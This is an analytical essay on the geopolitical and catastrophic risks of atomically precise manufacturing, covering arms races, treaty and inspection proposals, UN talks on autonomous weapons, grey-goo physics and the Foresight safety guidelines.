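Two countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. When machines can do the work, though, a country can turn its output into more workers, so a larger economy might grow at a higher percentage rate than a smaller one. Forethought models this as Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. If one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and they do not trade or share technology, the larger bloc has 86% of the total by the time it has grown tenfold and 98% by the time it has grown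 a hundredfold.

The leader has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought thinks a similar rise could take the United States alone to about 70%. (The eightfold increase must apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times a quarter is more than the whole.)

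The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century because imitating is easier than inventing. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by directing production abroad, and the new machines would end up there. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could probably outgrow other countries, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely case is a group of American allies extending today's export controls on AI chips to shut out authoritarian countries.

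In a LessWrong discussion titled *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter argued that leaks would become rare once AI systems did the sensitive work, because no humans would know the secrets. On this view, even a small country could then pull ahead if it had a long enough head start in AI and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

APM would strengthen both the argument and the objection. A leader could grow much faster, but a thief who stole the design files and one kilogram of working equipment could, with enough power, turn that kilogram into a million tonnes in 90 days at Snodin's pace. A robot economy would be far harder to steal because it consists of thousands of different factories.

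Forethought deliberately leaves out military responses, which may matter most. A country that expected to become irrelevant within a few years would have a strong reason to attack or blockade the leading country while it still could. Peaceful growth could therefore create the same pressure for an early strike as an arms build-up. The stakes would be higher still if the leading country could use its position to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so claiming those resources could make a temporary lead permanent.

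### Would authoritarian states have an advantage?

In a January 2026 podcast, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought discussed whether authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in fast industrial growth. Such a regime might lose the race to advanced AI and still win the race to build factories. Rapid growth would require huge amounts of land and power, and people would have to put off consumption so that more output could go into new machines. A government that can ignore local objections and voters could secure the land and power, and hold down consumption, sooner.

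The usual reply is that repression hurts innovation. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) describes how China's leaders got around this by combining firm political control with selective economic openness. They invested heavily in education and let scientists, students and businesspeople take part in global networks.

China's record shows that an authoritarian state can grow quickly and innovate, but China depended on contact with the rest of the world to do so. A state trying to outgrow everyone else would have to restrict that contact to protect its secrets. AI could weaken this constraint, because a ruler would have less need for well-travelled scientists if AI did the inventing. AI could also hold back countries that rely on imitation. On a March 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast*, the economist Phil Trammell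 discussed whether autocracies could outgrow democracies and why poorer countries might stop catching up with richer ones.

Davidson and MacAskill also suggested that a country with twice its rival's output could have a thirty-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Higher output alone does not produce such a lead today. American output is about eight times Britain's, yet British technology is not decades behind, because the two countries share so much of it. The estimate is plausible only if the larger country can keep its inventions to itself, and the argument about outgrowing the world depends on the same condition.

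### Why an arms race might not happen

Umbrello and Baum think writers have overstated these dangers. Of roughly 200 countries, only ten have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended race. Nothing comparable happened with chemical or biological weapons. States constantly improve their forces, but this seldom causes a war. Umbrello and Baum cite a 2013 report by Drexler and Dennis Pamlin for the view that an APM arms race might never start and might not lead to war if it did.

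The nuclear record is less reassuring than it looks, because nuclear weapons are expensive and difficult to make, while APM would make other weapons much cheaper and easier to produce. Biological weapons are a better comparison, since they are cheaper than nuclear weapons and most states have still chosen not to build them. But many armed forces regard them as hard to control and of little use in battle. APM could improve the weapons that armed forces already want, such as aircraft, sensors and guided missiles, so states would have less reason to hold back.

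HCSS, a Dutch security institute, reviewed 59 foresight studies in *Future Issue Nanotechnology* (2009) and found it unclear whether nanotechnology would start an arms race between great and medium powers, even though new weapons might make many existing ones obsolete. The review covered nanotechnology in general, so it provides little evidence about self-copying factories.

Umbrello and Baum also argue that a race would probably not be for weapons of mass destruction. Most states have been moving towards precise weapons with small explosive yields, which let them hit military targets while killing fewer people nearby. A state with a nanofactory would presumably use it to make more of the weapons it already preferred. Its arsenal could then deter attack without risking a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail around the world.

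### Fewer nuclear weapons, or more?

Cheap precise weapons might even help states give up nuclear ones. Umbrello and Baum point out that the United States has tried to give conventional precision weapons some of the roles nuclear weapons used to have. Russia seemed interested in doing the same but found the weapons expensive. If APM made them cheap, the two countries might agree to nuclear disarmament, and other nuclear states might eventually follow. Umbrello and Baum think the benefit could be as large as the one APM might bring by limiting climate change.

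They accept that armed forces would be more willing to use precise weapons than nuclear ones, but reply that all precise weapons have this drawback, and that if deterrence failed, the resulting war would be far less destructive. That holds only if the war stays conventional. Two nuclear-armed states that began with precise strikes could still end up using nuclear weapons, and each would worry that the other's missiles were aimed at its nuclear forces.

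Michael Aird, who has studied nuclear risk, fears that APM could help more states acquire nuclear weapons. Mechanosynthesis cannot turn one element into another, so a state would still need nuclear material. But cheaper and more capable industrial equipment of every kind would make a weapons programme easier to carry out.

Gubrud expected states that fell behind in APM to keep their nuclear weapons and build more. APM might let leading states shelter their whole populations and build huge numbers of interceptors, so a small arsenal might no longer deter them. Nuclear weapons would still be useful, partly because radiation would damage nanoscale machinery. He noted that states had made about 125,000 warheads since 1945 without straining their economies to the limit. By his estimate, a country such as China or India could build tens of thousands in about a decade with conventional methods.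 He could imagine arsenals in the millions if states used APM.

Which of these effects would prevail depends largely on how evenly APM spreads. If Russia and the United States both had cheap precise weapons, each could give up warheads without falling behind, but if only one had them, the other would have strong reason to keep and expand its nuclear forces. Events since 2018 do not support the optimistic view. Drones have made precise attack much cheaper, yet China's nuclear arsenal has more than doubled and no nuclear state has disarmed.

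### Attack, defence and the time to react

The case for alarm depends most on whether attacking with APM weapons would be easier than defending against them, which Phoenix and Treder call one of the biggest unanswered questions. If defence were easier, several states could have nanofactories without much fear of one another, even if some were unreliable. If attack were much easier, even a cautious government would want to strike first or keep the technology from everyone else. The balance could also differ between places, since a country might be able to defend its territory but not its satellites.

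The more hopeful case depends on states having time to notice what is happening and respond. The limits on energy, heat and testing would give them some time, probably months, but AI could shorten it. Gubrud argued that fully automated factories run by advanced AI would create the same military dilemmas without APM, only more slowly. He thought governments might have time to get used to production systems that copy themselves if APM came before advanced AI. If APM came second, which is now very likely, the move from a laboratory breakthrough to full-scale deployment would probably be too fast for anyone to control.

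Phoenix and Treder asked readers to examine with particular care the argument that atomically precise manufacturing would cause instability, because a government that wrongly accepted it might start a war to prevent an arms race that would never have happened.

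## What agreements between states have been proposed?

No international agreement deals specifically with atomically precise manufacturing, and the proposals for one come from researchers rather than governments. Most would ban dangerous products and allow peaceful uses. Inspectors could enforce such a ban on weapons that they can see or chemically identify. Controlling the factories would be much harder, because the same machine could make both medicines and missiles.

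### Limits before deployment

The most detailed proposal is in *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), by the German physicist Jürgen Altmann. He works on preventive arms control, which means limiting a military technology before anyone deploys it. The idea dates from the Cold War, when the superpowers introduced hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and missiles with several warheads, and then found it very hard to agree on reductions.

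Researchers using this method study how a technology works and what armed forces would do with it. They ask whether it would undermine existing treaties or the laws of war, make a surprise attack more tempting, start an arms race, spread to more states, or harm people and the environment in peacetime. If the dangers are serious, they design limits on the technology and ways to verify compliance.

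Altmann applied the method to nanotechnology in general, most of which has nothing to do with APM. Nearly every military use would encourage an arms race, so this test did little to separate the worst cases from the rest. Using the other tests as well, he picked out seven areas that needed limits. He relied on the existing conventions for new chemical and biological weapons, and mainly recommended new bans for the other areas.

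| Technology | Recommended limit | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Free-standing sensors | None smaller than 3 to 5 cm | Important civilian uses |
| Missiles | None smaller than 20 to 50 cm | Fireworks, rescue lines for ships |
| Small arms and ammunition | None without metal | None, but urgently needed designs could carry metal patterns that detectors can see |
| Mobile robots | None smaller than 20 to 50 cm | Surgery, pipe inspection, damaged buildings, space exploration |
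| Reusable armed vehicles without a crew | None of any size | None |
| Implants and other changes to the body | Ten-year moratorium | Medical treatment |
| Space weapons | None | None |

He chose size limits largely because inspectors can check a robot's size by looking at it. To enforce a ban on certain guidance chips, they would have to open every weapon an army owned, which no army would allow. He would also let inspectors carry portable microscopes and visit civilian laboratories.

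Most of the bans would start at the development stage and leave research unrestricted, because research is usually open and often has peaceful uses. He would also restrict research on machines that could copy themselves, because the first one might be impossible to contain. He thought checking compliance would be cheap, since an inspection agency employs hundreds of people and costs tens of millions of dollars a year, while the weapons it makes unnecessary cost billions.

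A review in Forum on Physics & Society, a newsletter for American physicists, praised Altmann's plan for outlawing the worst uses while sparing helpful products. But much of the plan is now out of date. Its ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would have required the United States to remove the Hellfire missiles from its Predator drones when most armed forces had nothing similar. Armies now use small quadcopters as weapons in large numbers, and shops sell very similar ones for photography. Altmann had warned that a military ban could not last once civilians were using the same machines everywhere. States would have had to accept his limits before there was a market for the products, but they did not do so.

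### Why APM needs more than a list of bans

Altmann assessed APM separately, under the name "molecular nanotechnology", and it did badly on most of his criteria. If a state could make almost unlimited numbers of weapons at little cost, treaties that limit the number of weapons would no longer make sense. He proposed no detailed limits because nobody knew what the machines would look like. He recommended studying first whether the technology was feasible, and then how to limit and inspect it.

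A reviewer at the Foresight Nanotech Institute (now the Foresight Institute) thought the book achieved its main goal but found its account of molecular nanotechnology "very seriously out of date". The criticism is fair, since the book dwells on universal assemblers and self-copying robots, which Drexler had already dropped in favour of nanofactories. But the outdated account makes little difference to arms control, because limiting the number of factories that can build other factories is just as hard as limiting the number of self-copying robots.

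The book outlines a possible system of control in which states would confine production to a few installations and inspectors could go anywhere at any time. The rules would cover both civilian and military work, and inspections would be as thorough as those governments already carry out at home to enforce safety and criminal law. Altmann argues that anyone who doubts such inspections could work between states should also doubt that they work within states, where firms and criminals also have secrets to hide.

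The comparison holds for the technical side of inspection but not for enforcement, because nobody can force a nuclear-armed state to open its bases the way police can force their way into a warehouse. He recognises this problem and concludes that, if only inspections that stop armies from functioning can make people safe, states will have to rely less on armies and move towards an international monopoly of legitimate force. The main objection to his approach as a plan for APM is that it depends on a political change far bigger than the treaty.

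His account of the danger draws on Gubrud, who coined the term "early advantage instability" for a situation in which a small head start could decide the outcome. If Gubrud is right, a treaty that capped finished weapons would come too late. An effective treaty would have to be in force before anyone had a working system and cover the development and testing of the manufacturing equipment. At that stage, however, governments would probably still disagree about whether the technology was possible, and few governments negotiate seriously about technology they don't believe is possible.

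Altmann also suggested that the leading country could gain time by holding back unilaterally. The United States was then spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined, so it had little competition. The same step would achieve less for APM today, because the leading published work comes from a private company in Canada.

### A treaty for "inner space"

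Howard (2002), who edited the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, drafted two possible treaties in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*. He started from the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which keeps weapons of mass destruction out of orbit and reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes. He applied the same idea to "inner space", the world of atoms and molecules.

His milder draft would allow nanotechnology for peaceful purposes only and ban all nanotechnological weapons. Each government would have to authorise and supervise the work of its companies and laboratories, and would be liable for any damage they caused abroad. Each government would also tell the UN what work was going on and where. Member states would inspect one another's facilities after giving reasonable notice.

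Giving notice of an inspection does little harm on the Moon, where nobody could hide a base quickly, but the owner of a small factory could delete a file or drive the machine away before the inspectors arrived. Howard himself pointed out that inspectors would have far more sites to visit than in space, that companies would want to protect their secrets, and that nobody had agreed where defence ends and offence begins. For example, the US Army had just given the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $50 million to develop protective suits for soldiers, which would help in attack as well as defence.

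The stricter draft would ban nanotechnology completely. A new Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would run a worldwide monitoring system and carry out challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites at another state's request. It could refer offenders to the UN Security Council.

A complete ban is simpler to enforce in one respect, because inspectors would not have to work out what a facility was for. But the article defines nanotechnology as engineering below 100 nanometres, which includes making every modern computer chip. Howard even accepted that the logic of his ban led to abolishing nuclear power and nuclear research. A ban on nanofactories alone would be much less disruptive today, since there is no industry to close, although it would give up whatever benefits nanofactories might bring.

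He saw no realistic chance of early negotiations on either draft and asked only that governments start discussing the subject. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, had received a suitable agenda item on new types of weapons of mass destruction in 1978 but had left it dormant. He also acknowledged that diplomats cannot write good rules until they know what the technology can do, and that by then it may be too late to control it.

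### Where the existing conventions stop

Two treaties already ban some of the worst weapons a nanofactory could make. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits toxic chemicals intended as weapons, however they are made, so it would cover a nerve agent from a nanofactory. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 does the same for microbes, other biological agents and toxins.

Altmann found gaps in the wording of the chemical and biological conventions. The chemical convention applies to substances that harm people or animals through "chemical action on life processes", so it might not cover a microscopic machine that cut or heated a cell from inside. It also leaves out chemicals aimed at plants or equipment. The biological convention does cover attacks on crops and materials, but an entirely artificial machine is not clearly a biological agent.

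He proposed that the members agree on how to read the texts. They would treat any damage done by an agent smaller than a cell as chemical action and apply the biological convention to artificial systems that can enter an organism. He considered a tidier option, a third convention on artificial agents in the body, but decided against it for the time being because negotiating it would be complicated and reopening the old treaties might weaken them.

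The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and new interpretations of it would not add any. States began negotiating an inspection system in 1995, but the talks stopped in 2001 after the United States withdrew its support. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can visit civilian industry as well as military sites.

Existing agreements cover conventional weapons such as drones and guided missiles much less thoroughly, though most armed forces would probably want these from APM. Altmann hoped to extend the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe to other regions. The treaty limited the numbers of tanks, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons, and its definitions did not mention crews, so a robot tank would have counted. But Russia left the treaty in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended it. Limits on numbers also work best when weapons take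 years to replace, and APM could shorten that time.

Neither the Chemical Weapons Convention nor the Biological Weapons Convention restricts nanofactories. Both ban agents based on their intended use, so they can cover substances invented after the treaties were written. But this also means that a nanofactory would be legal as medical equipment until someone loaded a design file for a banned agent.

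### What could inspectors count?

Nuclear inspectors have unusual advantages. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosion, and concentrating it takes large halls of centrifuges. Plutonium comes from reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, assumes that a first bomb needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in concentrated form. Its inspectors can weigh what enters and leaves a plant, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for telltale particles. Altmann points out that the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water needed no inspectors because other states could detect explosions from a distance.

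A nanofactory would offer almost none of these signs. Howard quotes Drexler's comparison from *Engines of Creation* that bombs need rare isotopes, while a dangerous replicator could consist of ordinary elements. The factory's raw material is also ordinary. A kilogram of natural gas is about one part in three trillion of annual world production, so nobody would notice its diversion.

A count of the factories would soon be out of date, because they could multiply between inspections. If monthly inspections missed one kilogram of equipment, it could grow to a tonne before the next visit, at Snodin's three-day doubling time. If each kilogram took 200 kilowatt-hours to make, the last doubling would draw about 1.4 megawatts, roughly what a medium-sized conventional factory uses.

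Even an accurate count would reveal little about a state's intentions. Turning reactor fuel into material for a bomb takes further enrichment, which gives inspectors some time to notice, but someone with a legal nanofactory could switch from making water filters to making weapons by changing the design file. Altmann found a similar problem with armed robots. He concluded that inspectors could not verify a rule requiring a human to approve each shot, because the owner could easily change the software after an inspection. He was still willing to keep the rule because courts and other states can judge behaviour in war after the event, though that is less reassuring when the violation might decide the war.

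Electricity use is probably the best thing left to measure, because a huge build-up would need too much power to hide. But one megawatt would be enough to make 120 kilograms of products a day, or about 44,000 one-kilogram drones a year. Inspectors who watched only for large power supplies would therefore miss a state preparing a surprise attack on a few hundred important targets, although they would catch one preparing for a world war.

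If states confined production to a few sites, as Altmann suggests, inspectors could stay there permanently and watch every job. The danger would then come mainly from undeclared factories.

### Would better sensors solve the problem?

Umbrello and Baum reply that APM would also help inspectors. It could provide cheap, precise sensors for chemical and biological agents. It might make arsenals smaller, but it might also make small ones easier to find.

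They are probably right about chemical and biological weapons, because a sensor can recognise the molecules of a nerve agent or a virus. Cheap sensors could also help guard declared factories by recording what each one makes and detecting any tampering. They would probably be less useful for finding a hidden nanofactory, because its raw materials are everywhere, it may give off no unusual substance, and the only evidence of wrongdoing may be in a data file.

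False alarms would be a serious problem in a wide search. Suppose inspectors scan a million buildings, ten of which contain a hidden nanofactory. Their sensor detects 99% of the factories but also gives a false alarm in 1% of the other buildings. They would get about 10,000 alarms, of which about ten would be real. They could visit each building that set off an alarm, but a factory that fits in a suitcase might have been moved by then.

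Altmann considered using tiny monitors to look for illegal self-copying machines. Finding even one machine would take a huge number of monitors, and he feared that they would give states new ways to cheat. An army could also use the same swarm to choose targets. He therefore wanted treaty sensors to be at least a few centimetres across, fixed in place and connected by cable. These would work in a declared factory but would be nearly useless for searching a whole country. An effective search would require states to let foreign inspectors spread the kind of device that his plan would ban.

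Inspectors would also lack the best sensors while the first state was secretly building a nanofactory, because those sensors would come from working nanofactories.

### Thirteen years of talks on killer robots

Umbrello and Baum point to the UN talks on autonomous weapons as a model of how negotiations might go. These weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. At that time, according to Fortune (2021), such weapons were still largely science fiction.

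By 2021, armed forces were beginning to deploy autonomous weapons. Klare's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (2022) reports that a review conference that December ended without binding controls. In November 2023, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on these weapons, described in The Ploughshares Monitor's *A first-ever resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023). A year later, the Assembly called for informal talks in New York during 2025, as Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024) reports.

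An expert group finished three more years of work in September 2026. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that 128 countries had agreed to the group's text. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

The governments met again in November 2026 and reached a compromise early on the 21st. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that they gave themselves two years to propose rules, which could be binding or optional. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function.

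States have agreed to start writing rules after 13 years of discussion. If they meet their deadline, they will finish the text 15 years after discussions began, and it may not be binding.

Starting early was not enough, because the main producers of the weapons did not want binding limits and the convention works by consensus. APM negotiations would probably face the same resistance from whichever states were ahead. Negotiators would also have less time. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast as it did in the last century, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it might, 13 years of talks would span 130 years of progress at the old rate. Even at Snodin's pace, a state with enough power could build a million tonnes of equipment in about an eighth of the time governments have just allowed for drafting.

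Other negotiations have gone better. In 1995 states agreed to ban the use of lasers designed to blind people. Altmann says this practically ended the development of such weapons, even though the agreement banned only their use. But armed forces had little interest in them. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines left the UN talks and completed a treaty in just over a year, without the United States, Russia or China.

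Altmann thought that if the United States would not join a treaty on nanotechnology, other countries should consider making one without it, as they did with mines. Such a treaty would at least bind its members and might influence American politics. This would be riskier with APM than with mines, because a country that gave up APM while its neighbour did not might soon be unable to defend itself, whereas a country can give up mines and still be reasonably safe if its neighbour keeps them.

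### Would abundance make states cooperate?

Drexler argues that states might want an agreement because, if advanced technology is about to make everyone far richer, each state can gain enormously by sharing the results. Taking everything would add fairly little to that gain, and a state that tried could lose all of it. He calls this reasoning "Paretotopian", after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off.

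In a simple model, two equal rivals can share a new source of wealth or fight over it. If they fight, the loser keeps a tenth of what it has today and the winner gets everything else. Suppose that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to a state, so its first billion matters far more than its hundredth. If total resources grow 100-fold, sharing gives each side two of these tenfold steps, while winning gives 2.3 and losing takes away one. Fighting is better than sharing only if 2.3p − (1 − p) > 2, where p is the chance of winning, so p must be above 91%.

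| Growth in total resources | Chance of winning needed if states value their own resources | Chance needed if they value only their share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 50% |
| 100-fold | 91% | 50% |
| 10,000-fold | 94% | 50% |

The middle column supports Drexler. As the prize grows, a state needs to be more confident of victory before it gives up a safe share. Sharing also becomes a smaller sacrifice. A state that already controlled all of a 100-fold gain could give away half and lose only 0.3 of a step.

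The main objection, shown in the last column, is that rivals may care about relative power. If a state values only its share of the total, abundance makes no difference, and it will fight whenever it thinks it is even slightly more likely to win than to lose. Real governments care about both their share and the absolute amount they have, so the effect of abundance would lie between the two columns.

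Even a government that wants only a high standard of living for its people may have to care about relative power. If it accepts half today, its rival could grow faster and take that half later. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest where defence is easier than attack, because a state that can protect its share has less reason to mind what its rival owns. Where attack is easier, both sides could prefer sharing and still race, unless each could check that the other was keeping its promise.

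## How could misuse by small groups and runaway replication be prevented?

Atomically precise manufacturing could cause a catastrophe without a war between states. A small group could use a nanofactory to make weapons, or someone could release machines that copy themselves until nobody can stop them. Runaway replication is easier to prevent, because useful manufacturing never requires a machine that can sustain itself from its surroundings. Misuse by small groups is a harder problem, because a factory that can make many useful things can also make weapons.

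The most promising control would limit the public to nanofactories that make approved products and cannot make more nanofactories. Somebody would still have to own the unrestricted machines that produce the restricted ones, and everyone else would have to trust that owner.

### When a few people are enough

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) classifies the ways a new technology could make the devastation of civilisation likely. In a "type-1" vulnerability, mass destruction becomes easy enough for a small group or even one person to cause. In a "type-2a" vulnerability, powerful states gain the means to do enormous damage and have strategic reasons to use them.

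Snodin thinks that if governments failed to regulate APM, ordinary people might get machines able to make dangerous pathogens, nuclear weapons (if they could obtain the nuclear material) or something worse. States might also use APM to build weapons that put humanity at greater risk than today's do. Snodin says one of these could be grey goo, developed on purpose.

Umbrello and Baum tentatively expect the military effects of APM to be good overall, partly because few groups want to cause destruction on a global scale. But if nanofactories are common, even a tiny proportion of their owners can be too many. If 100 million people own one and one in a million of them attempts mass murder, there will be 100 attempts. If controls have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To cut that to 1%, the controls would need about a 99.99% chance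 of stopping each attempt.

Those inputs are invented. Defences could also limit the harm from an attempt that got through; Umbrello and Baum give the example of faster vaccine development. Still, reducing the number of factories that can make weapons may be more practical than trying to identify every dangerous owner.

### How fast could grey goo spread?

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, made the first systematic attempt to quantify the grey goo scenario, in which self-replicating machines consume the living world. He called this "ecophagy". He calculated that, if heat is ignored, replicators could in theory consume the living world in about 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. He then looked for physical limits that would slow them down.

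Energy is one such limit. Ordinary rock contains too little usable energy to run the machines, so the main worry is machines that feed on living things. Even these would be short of energy. Freitas estimated that building a kilogram of diamond-like machinery takes about 100 megajoules, whereas burning a kilogram of wood releases about 19. The machines might therefore be unable to turn all the carbon they reached into copies of themselves, although they would still destroy whatever they consumed.

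Heat is a tighter limit, because the energy the machines used would warm their surroundings. Freitas estimated the shortest time for the last doubling as

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

where E is the energy the machines release, R is the Earth's radius, T is its surface temperature and P is the sunlight it absorbs. The terms ε and σ describe how readily a warm surface radiates heat. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming hotter, so faster replication means a higher temperature.

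If the machines warmed the planet by no more than 4°C, they would take about 20 months to finish and would give off roughly 10,000 terawatts, about 500 times humanity's total energy use. Finishing in less than about 12 days would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water.

Freitas concluded that fast replicators would give off detectable heat. Those slow enough to escape thermal monitoring would need many years, which would leave time to find them by sampling and respond. New plant growth might also replace what they consumed. He estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year to outpace this regrowth.

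Freitas's result depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, because the minimum time is proportional to the energy needed. Drexler had suggested that nearly reversible processes might need only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would cut the time from 20 months to about 14 hours. Freitas thought such efficiency unlikely, at least in early machines, since no known design came close. Even after long evolution, plants use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they capture.

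The planet's temperature would also give a late warning. In one of his examples, the machines can multiply at full speed until they weigh 50 million tonnes in total, when heat starts to slow them. An average warming of 4°C would itself be a disaster, so satellites would need to spot local hot areas much sooner. Even an early warning would be useful only if somebody had already prepared a defence.

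### What Freitas wanted governments to do

Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological machines that forage and copy themselves. He exempted ordinary biology, which already had safety rules, and computer simulations, which he considered essential preparation. He also wanted satellites to watch the whole Earth continuously for unexplained heat, and a long research programme on detecting and disabling replicators. If the technology later advanced far enough, monitors would sample land, sea and air directly.

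He expected defenders to have some advantages. They could prepare equipment in advance and would not need to spend effort on copying it, and disabling a complicated machine usually takes fewer resources than building one. A deliberate attack would be harder to stop than an accident, because the attackers could design the machines to stay hidden while multiplying.

Freitas and Merkle later summarised the study as showing that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort. They also reported Bill Joy's response that a global defensive shield would be too dangerous to deploy. Joy's *Wired* article had compared the danger to an autoimmune disease, in which the body's defences attack the body. Freitas preferred defensive machines that could not copy themselves, which would make a malfunction easier to contain, though a government could still misuse a worldwide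 fleet of them.

The moratorium is probably the most useful of his proposals, and it would require giving up almost nothing, because nobody today has a product that depends on foraging replicators. The satellites and defensive machines make sense only once someone is close to being able to break the moratorium.

### Why weapons rank above accidents

A machine that could start grey goo would have to collect mixed natural materials, break them down, power itself and build a complete copy of itself without help. Freitas thought such a machine was very unlikely to arise by accident. Its designers would have to solve many difficult problems that a factory designer could avoid.

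Phoenix and Drexler described the factory-based alternative in "Safe exponential manufacturing", published in *Nanotechnology* in 2004. None of the small machines inside the factory would be able to copy itself alone, move around, live on natural resources or change gradually through mutation. The Foresight Institute compares a machine removed from its factory to a light bulb taken out of its socket.

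Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could deliberately build a dangerous replicator, and they wanted a ban on anything resembling one. But they thought building one would take great effort for little reward, whereas weapons would be easier to build and would attract more money.

Others gave Open Philanthropy similar opinions. Phoenix thought somebody would probably try to make grey goo eventually, but he and Drexler expected other dangers to come sooner and be more likely. Jones and Adam Marblestone, a scientist who advised Open Philanthropy, also considered grey goo distant and perhaps unlikely. Open Philanthropy remained very unsure whether grey goo was possible and how much APM would help someone make it.

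The argument about rewards is persuasive for armies and most terrorists, since a weapon that consumes everything would also kill the people who released it. It is less persuasive for someone who wants to kill everyone. A government might also want such a weapon as a threat, even without intending to use it.

### A survey from 2008

Experts on catastrophic risk once gave a similar ranking in numbers. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, asking how likely various disasters were before 2100. Their *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* reports these median answers:

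| Cause | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The respondents put the chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons at 5%, ten times their figure for a nanotechnology accident. Weapons tied with superintelligent AI as the most likely single cause. In 2020 Michael Aird shared Open Philanthropy's review on a discussion forum and noted that the few published estimates suggested APM might be one of the largest risks to humanity's survival, but that it was hard to know what to conclude from them.

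The survey was informal, and its respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. They were experts on many risks, so their answers are weak evidence about molecular machinery in particular. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, which some respondents may have meant as zeros. They also warned that several biases could have affected the results.

The 5% estimate is also hard to reconcile with later opinion about feasibility. Even if the probability of consequential APM were 25%, the top of Snodin's range, an overall extinction risk of 5% would imply a one in five chance that the technology, if feasible, would kill everyone by 2100. The respondents in 2008 must have been much more confident that it would work, or extremely pessimistic about what would follow. The survey shows how seriously people took the subject then, but it is a poor estimate of the risk now.

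### The Foresight Guidelines

People who hoped to develop APM wrote safety rules for it long before the technology existed. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, with Drexler and Merkle among the participants. They were still debating whether their draft was ready when Joy's article appeared in April 2000. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version that June.

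The main rule in the 2000 version of the Foresight Institute's guidelines is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could make a machine depend on a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature. They could also broadcast its instructions from outside, so that it would stop when the signal stopped, or give it a fixed shutdown date.

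Other rules are meant to prevent evolution. Living things evolve because organisms often still function despite small errors in copying their genes. Under the guidelines, designers would encrypt a replicator's blueprint so that a single error turned the whole file into nonsense, and a faulty copy could have no working descendants. Replicating systems would also keep records of what they had made, and developers would share the means of production only with responsible parties who accepted the guidelines. Finished products would be freely available unless they threatened global security.

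In 2004 the Foresight Institute went further and told designers not to use self-replicating machines except in approved and controlled circumstances. This reflected Phoenix and Drexler's argument that manufacturing did not need them. The new version also turned the rules into scorecards, on which professionals, companies and governments would rate themselves from 0 to 5 on each point. A company that completely ignored a vital rule could still give itself 35 out of 40.

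The 2004 definition of a self-replicating machine covers any machine that contains both the equipment and the instructions to build another like itself. A nanofactory with its own design file in memory seems to fit this definition, although the guidelines were meant to permit nanofactories. Storing the file elsewhere would take the factory outside the definition, but the owner could reload it in seconds. The rule is therefore much better at preventing grey goo than at preventing the uncontrolled spread of factories.

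*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) allowed replicators that cannot survive on their own, because they might be useful in medicine or environmental monitoring. Jacobstein said the main danger from nanofactories was what people would make with them, including large quantities of cheap conventional weapons. He accepted that a skilled and determined group could defeat most built-in controls, and wanted an "immune system" of monitoring and countermeasures to deal with such attacks. Like Joy, he recognised that an attacker might turn this system against what it protected, but he thought several layers of security could make it worthwhile.

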